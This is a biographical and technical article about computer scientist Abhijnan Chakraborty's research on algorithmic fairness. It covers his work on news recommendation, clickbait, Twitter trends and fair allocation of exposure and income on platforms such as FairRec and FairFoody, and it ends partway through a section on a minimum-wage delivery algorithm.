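# Abhijnan Chakraborty: career and research on algorithmic fairness

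## Career, collaborators and research agenda

Abhijnan Chakraborty is a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Kharagpur. He studies whether online platforms treat the people who depend on them fairly, and designs algorithms to make the platforms fairer. His subjects have included news sites, Twitter, Amazon, ride-hailing, food delivery and, more recently, large language models, the programs behind chatbots.

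Four ideas recur in this work, and shopping for a phone charger on an online marketplace illustrates them all. Thousands of chargers are for sale, and a *recommender system*, software that chooses which items to show a user, picks the twenty that appear on the first page. On other sites the items are news stories or restaurants. The marketplace is a *two-sided platform*, meaning it connects customers, who want a decent charger, with producers (here the sellers), who want to earn a living, and its algorithms affect both. The producers compete for *exposure*, which is how often the platform shows their items to customers. A seller on page nine gets almost none and will sell very little, however good the charger. A researcher who suspects the marketplace of pushing its own brand cannot read the company's code, but can conduct an *algorithmic audit* by loading thousands of product pages, recording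 what appears on each, and comparing the tally with a stated standard, such as that chargers with similar prices and ratings should appear about equally often.

### From Kharagpur to Saarbrücken and back

Chakraborty took an engineering degree at Jadavpur University in Kolkata, then a master's and a doctorate at IIT Kharagpur, according to his old staff profile at IIT Delhi, which gives no dates. His first papers were on subjects other than fairness. His page in dblp, a computer-science bibliography, begins with a 2011 paper on measuring road congestion with radio tags and mobile-phone technology. His own *Selected Publications* list at IIT Kharagpur begins in 2012 with *Detecting Overlapping Communities in Folksonomies*, which he wrote with Saptarshi Ghosh and Niloy Ganguly. A folksonomy is the collection of labels that builds up as a site's users tag items however they like, and overlapping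 communities are groups that share some members. Ghosh and Ganguly both went on to work with him for more than a decade.

Chakraborty worked on mobile systems at Microsoft Research India for two years before his doctorate, as he noted in *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2020), the announcement of a talk at IIT Kanpur. With Vishnu Navda, Venkata Padmanabhan and Ramachandran Ramjee, he developed LoadSense (2013), which lets a phone passively estimate how busy the mobile network is, so that background downloads can wait until it is less busy.

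Ganguly at Kharagpur and Krishna Gummadi at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS) in Saarbrücken, Germany, supervised Chakraborty's doctoral thesis, which was about recommending news. Gummadi's *Curriculum Vitae*, from about early 2018, lists Chakraborty as a doctoral advisee from 2015, the year of their first joint paper.

Chakraborty appears to have started his postdoc at MPI-SWS about nine months before he graduated from his doctorate. Ganguly gives his graduation date as January 2019. Chakraborty says he was a postdoctoral researcher at MPI-SWS for two and a half years, and he wrote on IIT Kharagpur's *Latest News* page that he joined Kharagpur in April 2024 after three and a half years at IIT Delhi. If there was no gap between the jobs, he started at Delhi around October 2020 and at MPI-SWS around April 2018. The other evidence fits these dates to within a few months.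 He presented his work at a doctoral symposium in April 2018, and the notice for the Kanpur talk places him in Saarbrücken in March 2020. He had probably more or less finished his thesis when he began the postdoc but had not yet been examined, though this is a guess.

He was an assistant professor of computer science at Delhi, where he was also affiliated with the School of Artificial Intelligence. He holds the same rank at Kharagpur.

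### What the collaborators brought

All but one of the 57 papers and talks on Chakraborty's list, which runs to early 2025, have co-authors. Gummadi is on 29 of them, Ganguly on 22 and Ghosh on 19.

Ganguly, who has been at Kharagpur since 2005, works on network science (the study of systems as points and the links between them), language processing and social computing. He founded the Complex Network Research Group, which has seven faculty members and around 40 doctoral students. He counts Chakraborty, Ghosh, Animesh Mukherjee and Gourab Patro among his former doctoral students, so much of Chakraborty's circle of co-authors goes back to this one group.

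Gummadi came from a different background, measuring very large computer systems from the outside. His group built Glasnost, a public tool that let people check whether their internet provider slowed down particular kinds of traffic. By Gummadi's count, more than four million people used it, as did telecom regulators in several countries. An audit of Amazon applies the same approach to a shop. By the time of Chakraborty's postdoc, Gummadi had also turned to fairness. He won a European Research Council grant in 2017 for a project on the foundations of fair social computing, according to *Krishna Gummadi's Short Bio* from MPI-SWS. Saarland Informatics Campus, in *Krishna Gummadi awarded ERC Advanced Grant*, put the sum at 2.49 million euros over five years.

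Ghosh finished a doctorate on online social networks under Ganguly in 2013, worked as a postdoc with Gummadi until 2016, and then returned to Kharagpur as a faculty member. He co-authored several of the early papers on news and of the later Amazon studies.

Mukherjee's background is in complex systems. His 2009 doctoral thesis treated the sets of speech sounds that languages use as self-organising networks, and he then spent two years at the ISI Foundation in Italy. In *Curriculum Vitae*, he gives his field as socio-technical systems, in which people and technology shape each other. He and Ghosh co-supervised the doctorate of Abhisek Dash, the first author of the Amazon studies. Dash then joined Gummadi's group as a postdoc, moving from Kharagpur to Saarbrücken as Ghosh and Chakraborty had.

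Asia Biega, whom Gummadi lists as Joanna, was one of his doctoral students from 2014. Chakraborty wrote *Fair Sharing for Sharing Economy Platforms* (2017), a workshop paper, with Biega, Aniko Hannak and Gummadi. It is the first entry on his list with "fair" in its title. Earlier titles use the word "bias", mostly about news. So Chakraborty's research began to shift from what readers see to what drivers and sellers get during his doctorate. Biega also worked with him on ride-hailing and donation websites. Her group at MPI-SP, the Max Planck institute for security and privacy, now turns concepts from data-protection law, such as the duty to collect no more data than necessary, into something engineers can apply, and develops ways to measure the harm online systems do to their users. The joint papers required a similar skill, because a concept like fairness has to be defined as a quantity before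 an algorithm can act on it.

Patro contributed knowledge of recommender systems and allocation mechanisms, the rules a group uses to divide things among its members. He is first author on FairRec, an algorithm for dividing exposure among producers, and completed a thesis on fairness in two-sided settings in 2024.

Chakraborty began publishing with Sayan Ranu and Amitabha Bagchi in 2022, while he was in Delhi, and their work together introduced food delivery to his research. The three wrote two papers on delivery workers' income with three younger researchers, Anjali Gupta, Ashish Nair and Rahul Yadav. Ranu has been a regular co-author since, on a 2023 paper about social commerce (selling through social networks) and a 2025 paper about classifying online shoppers.

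### Awards and present roles

Two fellowships supported Chakraborty's doctorate, one from Google India and the other the government's Prime Minister's Fellowship for Doctoral Research. Ganguly explains that such fellowships pay more than the normal doctoral scholarship, and that companies and the Indian government fund them to attract strong students. They are awarded more for a candidate's promise than for any particular result.

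Both paper prizes were for work on online news. *Stop Clickbait*, which Chakraborty wrote with Bhargavi Paranjape, Sourya Kakarla and Ganguly, won the best student paper award at ASONAM 2016, a conference on social network analysis. The notice for his 2020 talk lists this as the best paper award, but his own list and Ganguly's CV both have the narrower title, which is surely right. *Public Sphere 2.0*, on reader comments in online news, won the best poster award at the 2019 European Conference on Information Retrieval. He wrote it with Ankan Mullick, Sayan Ghosh, Ritam Dutt and Avijit Ghosh.

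In 2022 the Indian National Academy of Engineering made Chakraborty a Young Associate, an early-career distinction for engineers that he describes as among the highest of its kind in India. He also shared in a research grant from the Data Transparency Lab, which supports work on what happens to personal data online. This may be the 50,000-euro grant that Gummadi lists for 2017 and 2018, for a project on the demographic biases of news publishers and promoters on social media. The subject matches what the two were publishing at the time.

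At Kharagpur he leads the REsponsible AI Lab (REAL) and heads the Max Planck Partner Group on Responsible AI, which maintains a formal tie with the German research society behind MPI-SWS. He is also the founding principal investigator of Data Hub KGP ("Knowledge Gateway for AI Platforms"). He runs it with Plaban Kumar Bhowmick and Ganguly, using funding from alumnus Amod Malviya, according to IIT Kharagpur's *Sponsored Research and Industrial Consultancy*. He is a co-principal investigator of the National Digital Library of India, the country's largest digital library. Outside the university, he co-founded Latexio, a technology venture, and advises another, CoCreate Labs. His current work also extends beyond fairness. In late 2025 he and Ganguly won 2.8 million rupees from Turing Global India to build a dataset for improving the reasoning of language models, according to IIT Kharagpur.

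Chakraborty edited *Ethics in Artificial Intelligence: Bias, Fairness and Beyond* with Mukherjee, Juhi Kulshrestha and Srijan Kumar. Springer published it in January 2024. Kulshrestha was another of Gummadi's doctoral students, so three of the four editors came from the Kharagpur and Saarbrücken groups.

### Stated research method

Chakraborty describes two stages common to his research. He first gathers large-scale data from an online system and analyses it to see whether there is cause for concern. If there is, he develops a mechanism to remove or reduce the problem. He writes that the problems he picks usually have both an algorithmic and a societal side.

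His publications mostly fit this pattern. Some papers cover both stages, such as the clickbait study, whose subtitle begins "Detecting and Preventing". In other cases the stages are years apart. In 2017 he and five colleagues studied the demographics of the people who make topics trend on Twitter, and in 2019 he, Patro, Ganguly, Gummadi and Patrick Loiseau proposed a fairer way to choose what trends.

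In the Kanpur talk, Chakraborty explained why he worked on platforms in particular. Researchers had already found bias in algorithms for lending, hiring, criminal justice and healthcare, but he argued that most of them had concentrated on supervised classification and regression. In these tasks, a program learns from past cases with known outcomes to predict a category or a number for a new case, such as whether a borrower will repay. Fairness in other tasks remained comparatively unexplored, and he proposed to work on recommendation and matching (deciding which driver gets which passenger, for instance), where an algorithm has to respect the preferences of several groups at once.

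Fairness in recommendation and matching is a different problem from fairness in decisions such as lending. If a bank's credit model wrongly rejects too many applicants from one group, the bank can correct those decisions without necessarily denying loans to others. A page of recommendations has a fixed number of places, so when one seller gains exposure, another loses it. Customers may lose out if the page now shows them less suitable items. Unfairness can also build up over time. Sending a passenger to the nearest driver looks fair each time, but a thousand such choices can leave one driver much poorer than another.

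Fairness in this setting is largely a question of how to divide something scarce among people with competing claims, which economists and voting theorists have long studied. This helps explain why Chakraborty names tools from their fields alongside machine learning and network science. Computational social choice studies voting rules and other ways of turning many people's preferences into one decision, including how hard the result is to compute. The study of social welfare supplies measures of how well a whole group fares under a given division. Behavioural economics matters because the layout of a page influences what people do on it. In two papers on donation websites, from 2019 and 2020, Chakraborty, Nuno Mota, Biega, Gummadi and Hoda Heidari examined how the way a site presents its options affects inequality in who receives the money.

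An audit requires less from the platform than a remedy does. Researchers can often conduct an audit using what a company shows any visitor or data that users volunteer, as they did for a 2024 study of news on social media by Salim Chouaki, Chakraborty, Oana Goga and Savvas Zannettou. A remedy affects sellers or drivers only once a platform adopts it, and until then outside researchers can usually test it only on past data or in simulation.

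## Doctoral research on online news and social media

Chakraborty's doctoral thesis was titled *Designing news recommendation system: from mass media to social media*, according to Ganguly. Judging by the papers he published during his doctorate, the thesis was about what readers lose when algorithms and crowds do the work of newspaper editors. An editor decides which stories deserve the front page and can stop one subject or one noisy group of readers from dominating it. A website that ranks stories by clicks or shares has no such check unless someone designs one.

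Going back to human editors was not a simple solution. In *Who Makes Trends?*, Chakraborty, Messias and colleagues (2017) recalled that Facebook once had people vet its trending topics, and critics accused them of filtering the news. After Facebook removed them, critics accused it of promoting fake news.

### Headlines written for clicks

Most online news sites are free and earn their money from advertising, so they gain when people click a headline, even if the article disappoints. In *Stop Clickbait*, Chakraborty, Paranjape and colleagues (2016) set out to detect clickbait headlines anywhere on the web and let readers hide the ones they disliked.

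Chakraborty and his colleagues took ordinary headlines from 18,513 articles on Wikinews, where contributors follow a style guide and check each story before publication. For clickbait, they collected 8,069 articles from five sites, including BuzzFeed and Upworthy, in September 2015. These sites also publish some ordinary news, so six volunteers labelled the headlines, with at least three judging each one. Most of the volunteers judging a headline had to call it clickbait for it to count, and 7,623 did. The final dataset had 7,500 headlines of each kind.

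Clickbait headlines averaged ten words and news headlines seven, because clickbait tends to use full sentences while news headlines drop small words. Contractions such as "you'll" appeared in about 22% of clickbait headlines and 0.6% of news headlines. The team used 14 features of this sort to build a classifier, a program that sorts headlines into clickbait and news. Some features described sentence structure, such as the longest gap between two grammatically linked words. Others recorded opening numerals, odd punctuation, slang, stock phrases and exaggerated words like "gut-wrenching". The rest scored short sequences of words or parts of speech by how typical they were of clickbait ("how well do you") or of news ("dies at age").

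The best version classified 93% of headlines correctly, compared with 76% on the same data for Downworthy, an existing browser add-on that uses a fixed list of phrases. All the ordinary headlines came from Wikinews, which has a house style, so the program may have scored well partly by learning to recognise that style.

Blocking was harder because readers' tastes differ. Twelve regular news readers went through 200 clickbait headlines and marked the ones they would click and the ones they would block. On average, two readers both wanted to block only 15% of the headlines that at least one of them wanted to block, so each reader needed a personal filter. The most accurate filter compared the wording of headlines. It kept common words and replaced most others with their part of speech, so that a quiz headline about one television show became a template that fitted similar quizzes about other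 shows. It then blocked a new headline if its template was closer to those of headlines the reader had blocked than to those of headlines the reader had clicked. This filter matched the readers' choices 81% of the time, compared with 75% for a filter that compared topics and 72% for a mixture of the two.

The team put both parts into an extension for the Chrome browser. It sent the text of each link on a page to a server, which ran the classifier, and it placed a green button beside suspected clickbait. Readers could click the button to block similar headlines or report a mistake. They could also flag clickbait that the extension had missed, and the server retrained the classifier every day on their feedback.

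Thirty-seven people used the extension in April 2016, and detection was 94% accurate across the sites they visited, so the classifier worked on more than Wikinews. It was less precise on the *New York Times* site, where 17% of the headlines it flagged were not clickbait. Sixteen of the users blocked more than ten headlines each, and they judged 89% of the extension's later automatic blocks correct. These figures depend on users reporting errors, and users probably left some unreported, so the true accuracy may be a little lower.

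### Fresh stories and important ones

News sites want front-page stories to be both recent and relevant, but these aims conflict. *Optimizing the Recency-Relevancy Trade-off in Online News Recommendations* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2017) studied front pages that are the same for every reader. It measured a story's relevance by the total views or shares it gets in its lifetime, which is unknown at publication. A site that shows the latest stories will therefore include many that few people want, but if it waits for view or share counts, its news will be old. Timeliness remains a central difficulty for news sites, according to *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (2025).

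Sites usually compromise by using recent popularity. The *New York Times* listed its most-viewed stories of the last day, and Twitter picked topics whose popularity had just jumped. Chakraborty and his co-authors proposed ranking stories by the views they had yet to receive, which they called *future impact*. A newly published story has yet to receive any of its views, so this ranking favours new stories, but only those that will attract many readers.

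A site has to estimate this number:

future impact = predicted lifetime views − views so far

If a story is predicted to reach 3,000 views and already has 1,200, its future impact is 1,800. The simpler of the two prediction methods was a linear regression on the number of views in each 15-minute period since publication, weighted according to how earlier stories had performed.

The clearest test used 15 days of clicks on Yahoo's front page from October 2011. Yahoo had shown the stories at random, so the clicks did not depend on an editor's choice of what to display. Each strategy picked ten stories every 15 minutes.

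| Strategy | Average age (hours) | Average lifetime views | Average views still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest stories | 4.9 | 1,821 | 1,376 |
| Sharpest rise in the last 15 minutes | 12.3 | 1,949 | 927 |
| Most views in the last 24 hours | 24.0 | 3,529 | 577 |
| Most lifetime views, with perfect foresight | 96.7 | 5,583 | 457 |
| Most future views, with perfect foresight | 8.1 | 2,969 | 1,912 |
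| Most future views, predicted by regression | 9.1 | 2,782 | 1,622 |

The predicted version beat the "sharpest rise" strategy on every measure. Compared with the most-viewed list, its stories were 15 hours fresher but had about a fifth fewer lifetime views. For *New York Times* stories shared on Twitter, it beat the equivalent of the most-viewed list on both freshness and popularity. It barely improved freshness on three German news sites, where the stories it picked averaged almost ten days old.

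Predictions are least reliable just after publication, when little data is available. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore tried a more cautious version, which gave up at most 1% of the total predicted future views to choose stories with less uncertain predictions. On all three datasets, this reduced actual future views more often than it increased them. On the Yahoo data, with regression, it reduced them at 53% of the selection times and increased them at only 25%. The team found that the cautious version worked better when traffic was unusual, such as when a major event broke.

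Views are also a crude measure of importance. In *Optimizing the recency-relevance-diversity trade-offs in non-personalized news recommendations*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) added a measure based on editors' choices. They collected a year of stories from the *Guardian* and the *New York Times* and trained a classifier to predict which ones editors had picked for the printed paper. The classifier used each story's summary, authors, topics and section, and the number of stories on the same topics in the past week. They took the predicted probability of selection as the story's importance and multiplied it by a score that falls as the story ages.

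Editors' choices could also leave gaps in what a reader saw, because they changed during the day. *New York Times* editors highlight about 20 top stories on the homepage, and the team recorded this list every five minutes for eight months. Lists 12 hours apart differed by almost 80%. The mix of subjects changed too. Real estate's share of the top stories was 71% smaller between 2 and 3 p.m. than between 6 and 7 a.m., and science's share was 36% larger, while politics and world news changed by less than 10%. A reader who always visited at the same hour could miss most of the coverage of a smaller subject without knowing it.

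To keep one subject from filling the page, the 2019 method scores the whole set of selected stories:

f(S) = Σᵢ φᵢ × Σₜ (1 / nₜ)

Here φᵢ is the future impact of story i, the second sum runs over the topics t that the story covers, and nₜ is the number of selected stories on topic t. Five equally important stories only about the same flood would together score no more than one alone. The algorithm starts with the stories of highest future impact and swaps stories in and out as long as the total rises. A site can also fix each section's share of the places. For example, if a tenth of its output is science, it can give science two of its 20 places.

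### Who makes a topic trend

Social media users collectively select which topics get attention. In *Who Makes Trends?*, Chakraborty and colleagues studied who these users are by looking at the promoters of Twitter's trending topics, meaning the people who posted on a topic before it trended. From July to September 2016, they collected a 1% sample of all tweets, along with the topics trending in the United States.

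Twitter profiles don't list race or gender, and few people state their age, so the team ran profile pictures through Face++, a commercial face-recognition service that estimates gender, age and one of three races (White, Black or Asian). They discarded pictures with no recognisable face or more than one, which left around 1.7 million American users as the reference population. The team compared these users with the promoters of 1,430 trending hashtags, each with at least 100 promoters whose demographics the team could estimate.

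The promoters' gender balance differed from the reference population's by a statistically significant amount for 61% of these trends. The figure was 77% for age, 80% for race, and 88% for all three together. Even a small gap can be statistically significant if a trend has enough promoters. The team also used a stricter standard, borrowed from American employment law, which counts a group as under-represented if its share of promoters is less than 80% of its share of the population. By this standard, women were under-represented more often than men, although they made up 53% of the users, and middle-aged Black women were under-represented most often.

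Some gaps were very large. Black users made up 14% of the reference population but 53% of the promoters of #GrowingUpInABlackChurch. Such an imbalance is reasonable for a hashtag about Black churches, and the team found that many unbalanced trends reflected a group's particular interests. Users who joined in after a topic began trending were closer to Twitter's overall mix. Trending therefore spread topics beyond the people who started them, which makes the choice of topics more important.

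Guessing demographics from photographs is the weak point of the study. When three volunteers labelled 100 of the pictures, Face++ agreed with the majority on gender for 88%, on race for 79% and on age group for 68%. The volunteers often disagreed among themselves about age, and their labels were guesses too. The software had no category for Hispanic people, and the team left out users without a clear picture of a single face. Since the team used the same software on promoters and on the reference population, errors that affect both equally should mostly obscure real gaps rather than create false ones. The population figures are less reliable. Face++ classed 18% of the American users as Asian, about four times the share in the census, and some of that difference may well be due to error.

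### Trending topics as an election

In *Equality of Voice* (2018), Chakraborty, Patro and colleagues proposed a remedy, which they presented at a conference in January 2019. They treated each round of trend selection as an election in which hashtags are the candidates and tweets are votes. This election is flawed because most people don't vote, some vote many times, and at least 3,000 candidates split the votes. In July 2017, an average of only 0.052% of the 15 million American users in the data voted in each round. The true share must have been higher, though probably still small, because the data came from a 1% sample of tweets, which misses most of what people post in a few minutes.

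Their replacement was the single transferable vote, a rule for filling several places in which each voter ranks the candidates. With n voters and K places, a candidate needs a quota of n/(K + 1), rounded down, plus one. A winner's votes beyond the quota pass to those voters' next choices. If nobody reaches the quota, the candidate with the fewest votes drops out and all its votes pass on in the same way.

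Suppose 100 users are choosing two topics. Thirty put A first, 28 put B, 22 put C and 20 put D. A's supporters rank B second and B's rank A second, while C's and D's supporters do the same with C and D. Counting only first choices picks A and B, so the 42 people who prefer C and D get nothing. Under the single transferable vote the quota is 34, which no topic reaches at first. D drops out, its 20 votes go to C, and C wins with 42. The second topic will be A or B, so each group gets one. If C's supporters named no third choice, B drops out with 28 votes to A's 30, and A wins. If they did, C's eight surplus votes go to A or B and may decide between them.

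The rule works best with a complete ranking from everyone, but people won't rank thousands of hashtags every 15 minutes, so the team estimated the rankings. On Twitter, they used data on whom people follow. Someone who follows several experts on a subject is probably interested in it, and a hashtag that several of those experts use is probably about it. The team matched interests to subjects to rank 1,000 candidate hashtags for each user in a random sample of 300,000, then moved any hashtags the user had tweeted to the top.

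They also used data from *Adresseavisen*, a Norwegian newspaper with 3.1 million online readers. For this dataset, they converted the time each reader spent on a story into a rating from one to five, then used patterns across all readers to predict ratings for unread stories.

To check the Twitter estimates, the team had ten volunteers rank ten hashtags in each of 15 rounds. The average correlation between their rankings and the estimated ones was 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement. The team reported 0.32 for random rankings, which is odd because this measure should average about zero for them. The estimates look useful, but it is hard to say how good they are.

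With these rankings, the single transferable vote gave more than 70% of Twitter users at least one of their ten favourite hashtags, compared with fewer than half under Twitter's own trends. With most other methods, women were under-represented among the users of over 40% of the chosen hashtags, and men among the users of about 15%. The single transferable vote made the two shares nearly equal. It also reduced the under-representation of Black and Asian users, though differences between racial groups remained.

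Much of the improvement seems to have come from counting the silent users, whatever the voting rule. When the team counted one vote for each user's estimated first choice and picked the hashtags with the most votes, the selection also satisfied more than 70% of users. The comparison with Twitter somewhat favors both methods, because the team measured satisfaction with the same estimated rankings that the methods used to choose hashtags.

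Very active users lose most of their advantage under this system, because a person who posts a hashtag fifty times still gets only one ranking. When the team counted every tweet as a vote, on average a quarter of users would have ranked a winning hashtag in their bottom tenth. Some winners were extremist slogans or spam that more than 90% of users disliked. Neither method that counted everyone's preferences picked any of these.

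Fake accounts are a separate threat. Chakraborty and colleagues estimated that forcing a topic into a list of ten would take about one account in eleven, or some 1.4 million in a population of 15 million. A topic with some genuine support would need fewer. They also cited a proof that working out how to vote tactically under this rule is computationally hard in the worst case, though real cases may be easier. An extreme topic can also get a place without manipulation if one user in eleven sincerely ranks it first, even if everyone else ranks it last.

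## Dividing exposure and income fairly on platforms

Ride-hailing and shopping platforms distribute jobs or exposure among individual producers thousands of times a day. In *Fair Sharing for Sharing Economy Platforms*, Chakraborty, Biega and colleagues (2017) argued that this repetition makes fairness easier to achieve. No single match can be fair to every driver who wanted it, because only one can take the passenger, but a driver who earns little one morning can make up for it later in the week.

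They proposed two standards. Under *parity*, all producers receive about the same total benefit over time. This ignores customers' needs, since a passenger who wants a large car gains nothing from a small one. Under *proportionality*, each producer's benefit should be proportional to what it deserved. The platform calculates this by adding up what the producer would have earned from every request, giving more weight to requests it suited well. The amount a driver deserves grows while they wait near passengers, but not while they are logged out. The platform then gives priority to suitable drivers who have received the smallest share of what they deserved, much as a computer shares a processor among competing tasks.

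Sühr, Biega and colleagues (2019) tested fairness over time in *Two-Sided Fairness for Repeated Matchings in Two-Sided Markets*, using a month of taxi records from 2016 that covered 1,462 drivers and 231,268 rides in a large Asian city. The company always sent the nearest free taxi. Half of the drivers shared 28% of the income, while the top fifth earned 40%. Chakraborty pointed out in his lecture slides, *Fairness in Two-Sided Platforms*, that differences in working hours did not explain the gap.

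The team simulated other rules, measuring a driver's income as the distance driven with passengers minus the distance driven to reach them. Giving priority to the drivers who had earned least almost eliminated inequality in total income, but it reduced the drivers' combined income by 41% and nearly tripled the distance they drove to reach passengers. A better method chose each round of matches to bring drivers closer to the highest total income any driver had reached. It reduced inequality by 13% without reducing combined income or increasing pick-up distance.

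That is a modest improvement, and Sühr and colleagues thought passengers benefited only because of where the taxis happened to end up in this dataset. Trying to equalise hourly income in the same way increased inequality in hourly income more than fivefold. The program kept using the highest hourly income on record as its target, even after the driver who had earned it logged off.

### A minimum for every producer

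Producers on recommendation platforms compete for a limited number of places in customers' lists. In *FairRec*, Patro, Biswas and colleagues (2020) first measured how exposure is divided when every customer sees the 20 most relevant products. The less exposed half of the producers received 32% and 5% of the exposure in two tests on Google's reviews of local businesses, and 11% in a test on the music site Last.fm. Always showing the products with the least exposure so far would even this out, but customers would get much less relevant lists, and some would lose far more than others.

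FairRec instead guarantees producers a minimum, which its designers compare to a minimum wage. The minimum comes from the *maximin share*, the most that a participant could guarantee itself by dividing the goods into bundles and receiving the worst one. Here the participants are the producers and the goods are places in lists. All places count equally, so the safest division is an even one. With m customers, k recommendations for each and n producers, the maximin share is:

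ℓ = mk/n, rounded down

The Google data had 11,172 customers and 855 businesses, so if each customer gets a list of 20 businesses, an equal share is about 261 places per business. A platform can also choose a lower minimum.

Customers bear some of the cost, and FairRec aims to share it fairly among them. Ideally no customer would prefer another's list, but this is often impossible. If two people want the same indivisible item, one of them will miss out. FairRec therefore makes the lists *envy-free up to one item*, meaning that nobody prefers another's bundle once some single item is removed from it. Formally, for any customers u and w there is a product p in w's list such that:

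Vᵤ(u's list) ≥ Vᵤ(w's list without p)

Here Vᵤ is the total relevance of a list to customer u.

The algorithm has two phases. In the first, it makes ℓ copies of every product and puts the customers in an arbitrary order. They take turns, and each receives the most relevant product that has copies left and is not already on their list. This phase ends when the copies run out, or when the customer whose turn it is already has every product that remains. In the second phase, the turns continue from where they stopped, with no limit on copies, until every list has k products.

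Suppose there are four customers, four products and two recommendations each, and everyone prefers A, then B, C and D. Showing everyone their top two gives A and B four places each and C and D none. The maximin share is 4 × 2 / 4 = 2, so FairRec makes two copies of each product:

| Turn | Customer 1 | Customer 2 | Customer 3 | Customer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | A | B | B |
| Second | C | C | D | D |

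Every product now has two places. Customers 1 and 2 envy nobody. Customers 3 and 4 would rather have A and C than B and D, but without A the other list has only C, and they prefer B to C. The division is therefore envy-free up to one item. The same reasoning works for longer lists. Someone who chooses later in a round still chooses before anyone's next turn, so removing the earlier customer's first pick ends the envy.

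The guarantees hold when there are more products than places in one list, but no more products than places in all the lists together (k < n ≤ mk). Every customer then gets exactly k products, and the lists are envy-free up to one item. Every producer gets at least one place, and at least n − k producers get their full maximin share. The other producers can fall short only if the first phase stops early. In that case, the customer who can't be given another product has at most k products, and all copies of every other product have been allocated. In the Google example, at least 835 of the 855 businesses are guaranteed their 261 places.

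Patro and colleagues compared FairRec with four simpler methods: recommending the most relevant products, random products, half of each, or the least exposed products. FairRec and the least-exposed method did best at getting producers to the minimum exposure. FairRec also kept relevance for customers close to the maximum. The team described the loss of relevance as marginal and showed it in graphs, but gave no figure. Popular producers lost exposure under FairRec. Counting any gain as zero, producers lost an average of up to 20% of the exposure they would have had if the most relevant products were recommended.

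The minimum gives producers little exposure when they greatly outnumber customers. The Last.fm data had 17,632 artists and 1,892 listeners, so even when each listener's list had 20 places, the minimum was two places per artist. With lists shorter than ten, it was zero.

### Exposure, income and merit

More exposure does not necessarily mean more income. FairRec counts every place in every customer's list equally, although people pay more attention to the top of a list and some customers are less interested in a product than others. In the example above, D's two places are in the lists of people who like it least of all the products. The experiments measured places, not sales, so they do not show whether the minimum would help anyone earn a living.

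A platform could also divide exposure by merit. Wang and Joachims (2021), in *User Fairness, Item Fairness, and Diversity for Rankings in Two-Sided Markets*, proposed a ranking method that gives groups of items exposure in proportion to their merit, measured as average relevance to users. The method also accounts for the greater attention that higher places receive. FairRec's minimum, by contrast, is the same for every restaurant, regardless of merit.

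In *Towards Fair Recommendation in Two-Sided Platforms*, the extended version of the FairRec paper, Biswas, Patro and colleagues (2022) answered this objection by arguing that relevance scores are estimates and may be too high for products that are already popular. Exposure in proportion to such scores would reproduce the inequality it was supposed to correct. This is a good reason not to rely on the scores alone, but it doesn't show that quality should be ignored. They also tested a version that gives higher-rated producers a higher minimum.

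FairRec's guarantees do not rule out a division that customers would like more. Biswas and colleagues themselves improved on it with FairRecPlus, which looks for circles of envy among customers. If Ann prefers Bob's list, Bob prefers Cara's and Cara prefers Ann's, giving each of them the list they prefer makes all three happier without changing how many places each product gets. FairRecPlus keeps FairRec's guarantees but takes longer to run.

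FairRec also assumes that producers do not care which customers see them, as *Two-Sided Matching Meets Fair Division* pointed out. That may be reasonable for songs, but freelancers care a great deal about who their clients are. *Almost Envy-free Repeated Matching in Two-sided Markets* (2020) studied a model in which both sides have preferences and fairness depends on the matches each participant accumulates over time.

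Changes to a platform's algorithm can also disrupt producers' exposure. In *Incremental Fairness in Two-Sided Market Platforms*, Patro, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) simulated three updates to recommender systems using Amazon and Google data. When an update took effect all at once, exposure changed by more than 100% for between 69% and 99% of items. These changes were presumably gains, since a loss cannot exceed 100%, and mostly went to items that had little exposure before. The team proposed introducing updates in stages while guaranteeing each customer a minimum level of relevance.

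### Sharing out food deliveries

*FairFoody* (Gupta, Yadav and colleagues, 2022) returned to the subject of income, using six days of data from a major food delivery company in three large Indian cities. The researchers assigned the orders with FoodMatch, an existing algorithm designed for fast delivery, and calculated what each courier would have earned. The top 10% of couriers received half of the income and the bottom 60% received a tenth. These figures are simulated and are not the company's actual payments.

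The inequality remained after the team adjusted for hours worked. Location explained it, but working at mealtimes did not. In one city, the top earners worked mostly in the west, where there were more orders, and the bottom earners worked more in the east.

Gupta and colleagues wanted couriers' incomes to be proportional to the time they were available. Finding the assignment with the smallest gap between the highest and lowest earners is computationally hard, even with two couriers and a fixed set of deliveries. That case amounts to splitting a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums, a problem for which no known fast method always works. FairFoody therefore uses a heuristic.

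The method collects orders for three minutes and, when there are many, groups those that one courier could deliver together. For each group, it considers couriers whose distance is within a set multiple of the nearest courier's. It calculates each courier's income per available hour after the delivery and subtracts the lowest current income among all couriers. A standard matching algorithm then finds the assignment with the smallest total of these differences. This favours low earners, and those who miss out in one round can catch up later.

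Choosing a more distant courier adds little to customers' waiting time because restaurants need time to cook. If a meal takes ten minutes to prepare, a courier nine minutes away can deliver it as soon as one who is two minutes away.

The team measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone earns the same and approaches 1 when one person earns everything. FairFoody reduced it from 0.51–0.56 to 0.035–0.047, while the average delivery took about 6 to 12 seconds longer. A method designed for taxis left the coefficient at about 0.32, even when set to consider only drivers' incomes. In one city, 23% of orders arrived after the 45-minute limit under that method, compared with 0.2% under FairFoody.

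Under FairFoody, the busiest couriers would lose a lot of work. In the smallest city, a courier at the 95th percentile went from 205 orders over the six days to 88. FairFoody also sends couriers on longer trips. *Gigs with Guarantees* (Nair, Yadav and colleagues, 2022), by the same six researchers, found that couriers worked 30–40% more under FairFoody than under FoodMatch to deliver the same orders. The model counts their pay for that time but does not deduct the extra fuel, so it overstates their gains. In the abstract of a 2022 talk, *Fairness in Food Delivery Platforms*, Chakraborty acknowledged that FairFoody also costs the platform more.

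### A guaranteed minimum wage

*Gigs with Guarantees* proposed a different algorithm, Work4Food, which guarantees couriers a minimum income for each hour they are logged in. The platform promises each courier a certain amount of work per logged-in hour and pays a top-up if there is too little. The rate of pay follows from the promise:

pay per hour of work = minimum hourly wage / hours of work promised per logged-in hour

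Suppose the minimum wage is 60 rupees an hour and couriers as a group are busy half the time. The platform promises half an hour of work per hour logged in and pays 120 rupees for each hour worked. A courier who logs in for eight hours is guaranteed 480 rupees. If the courier gets only three hours of work, worth 360 rupees, the platform pays the remaining 120.

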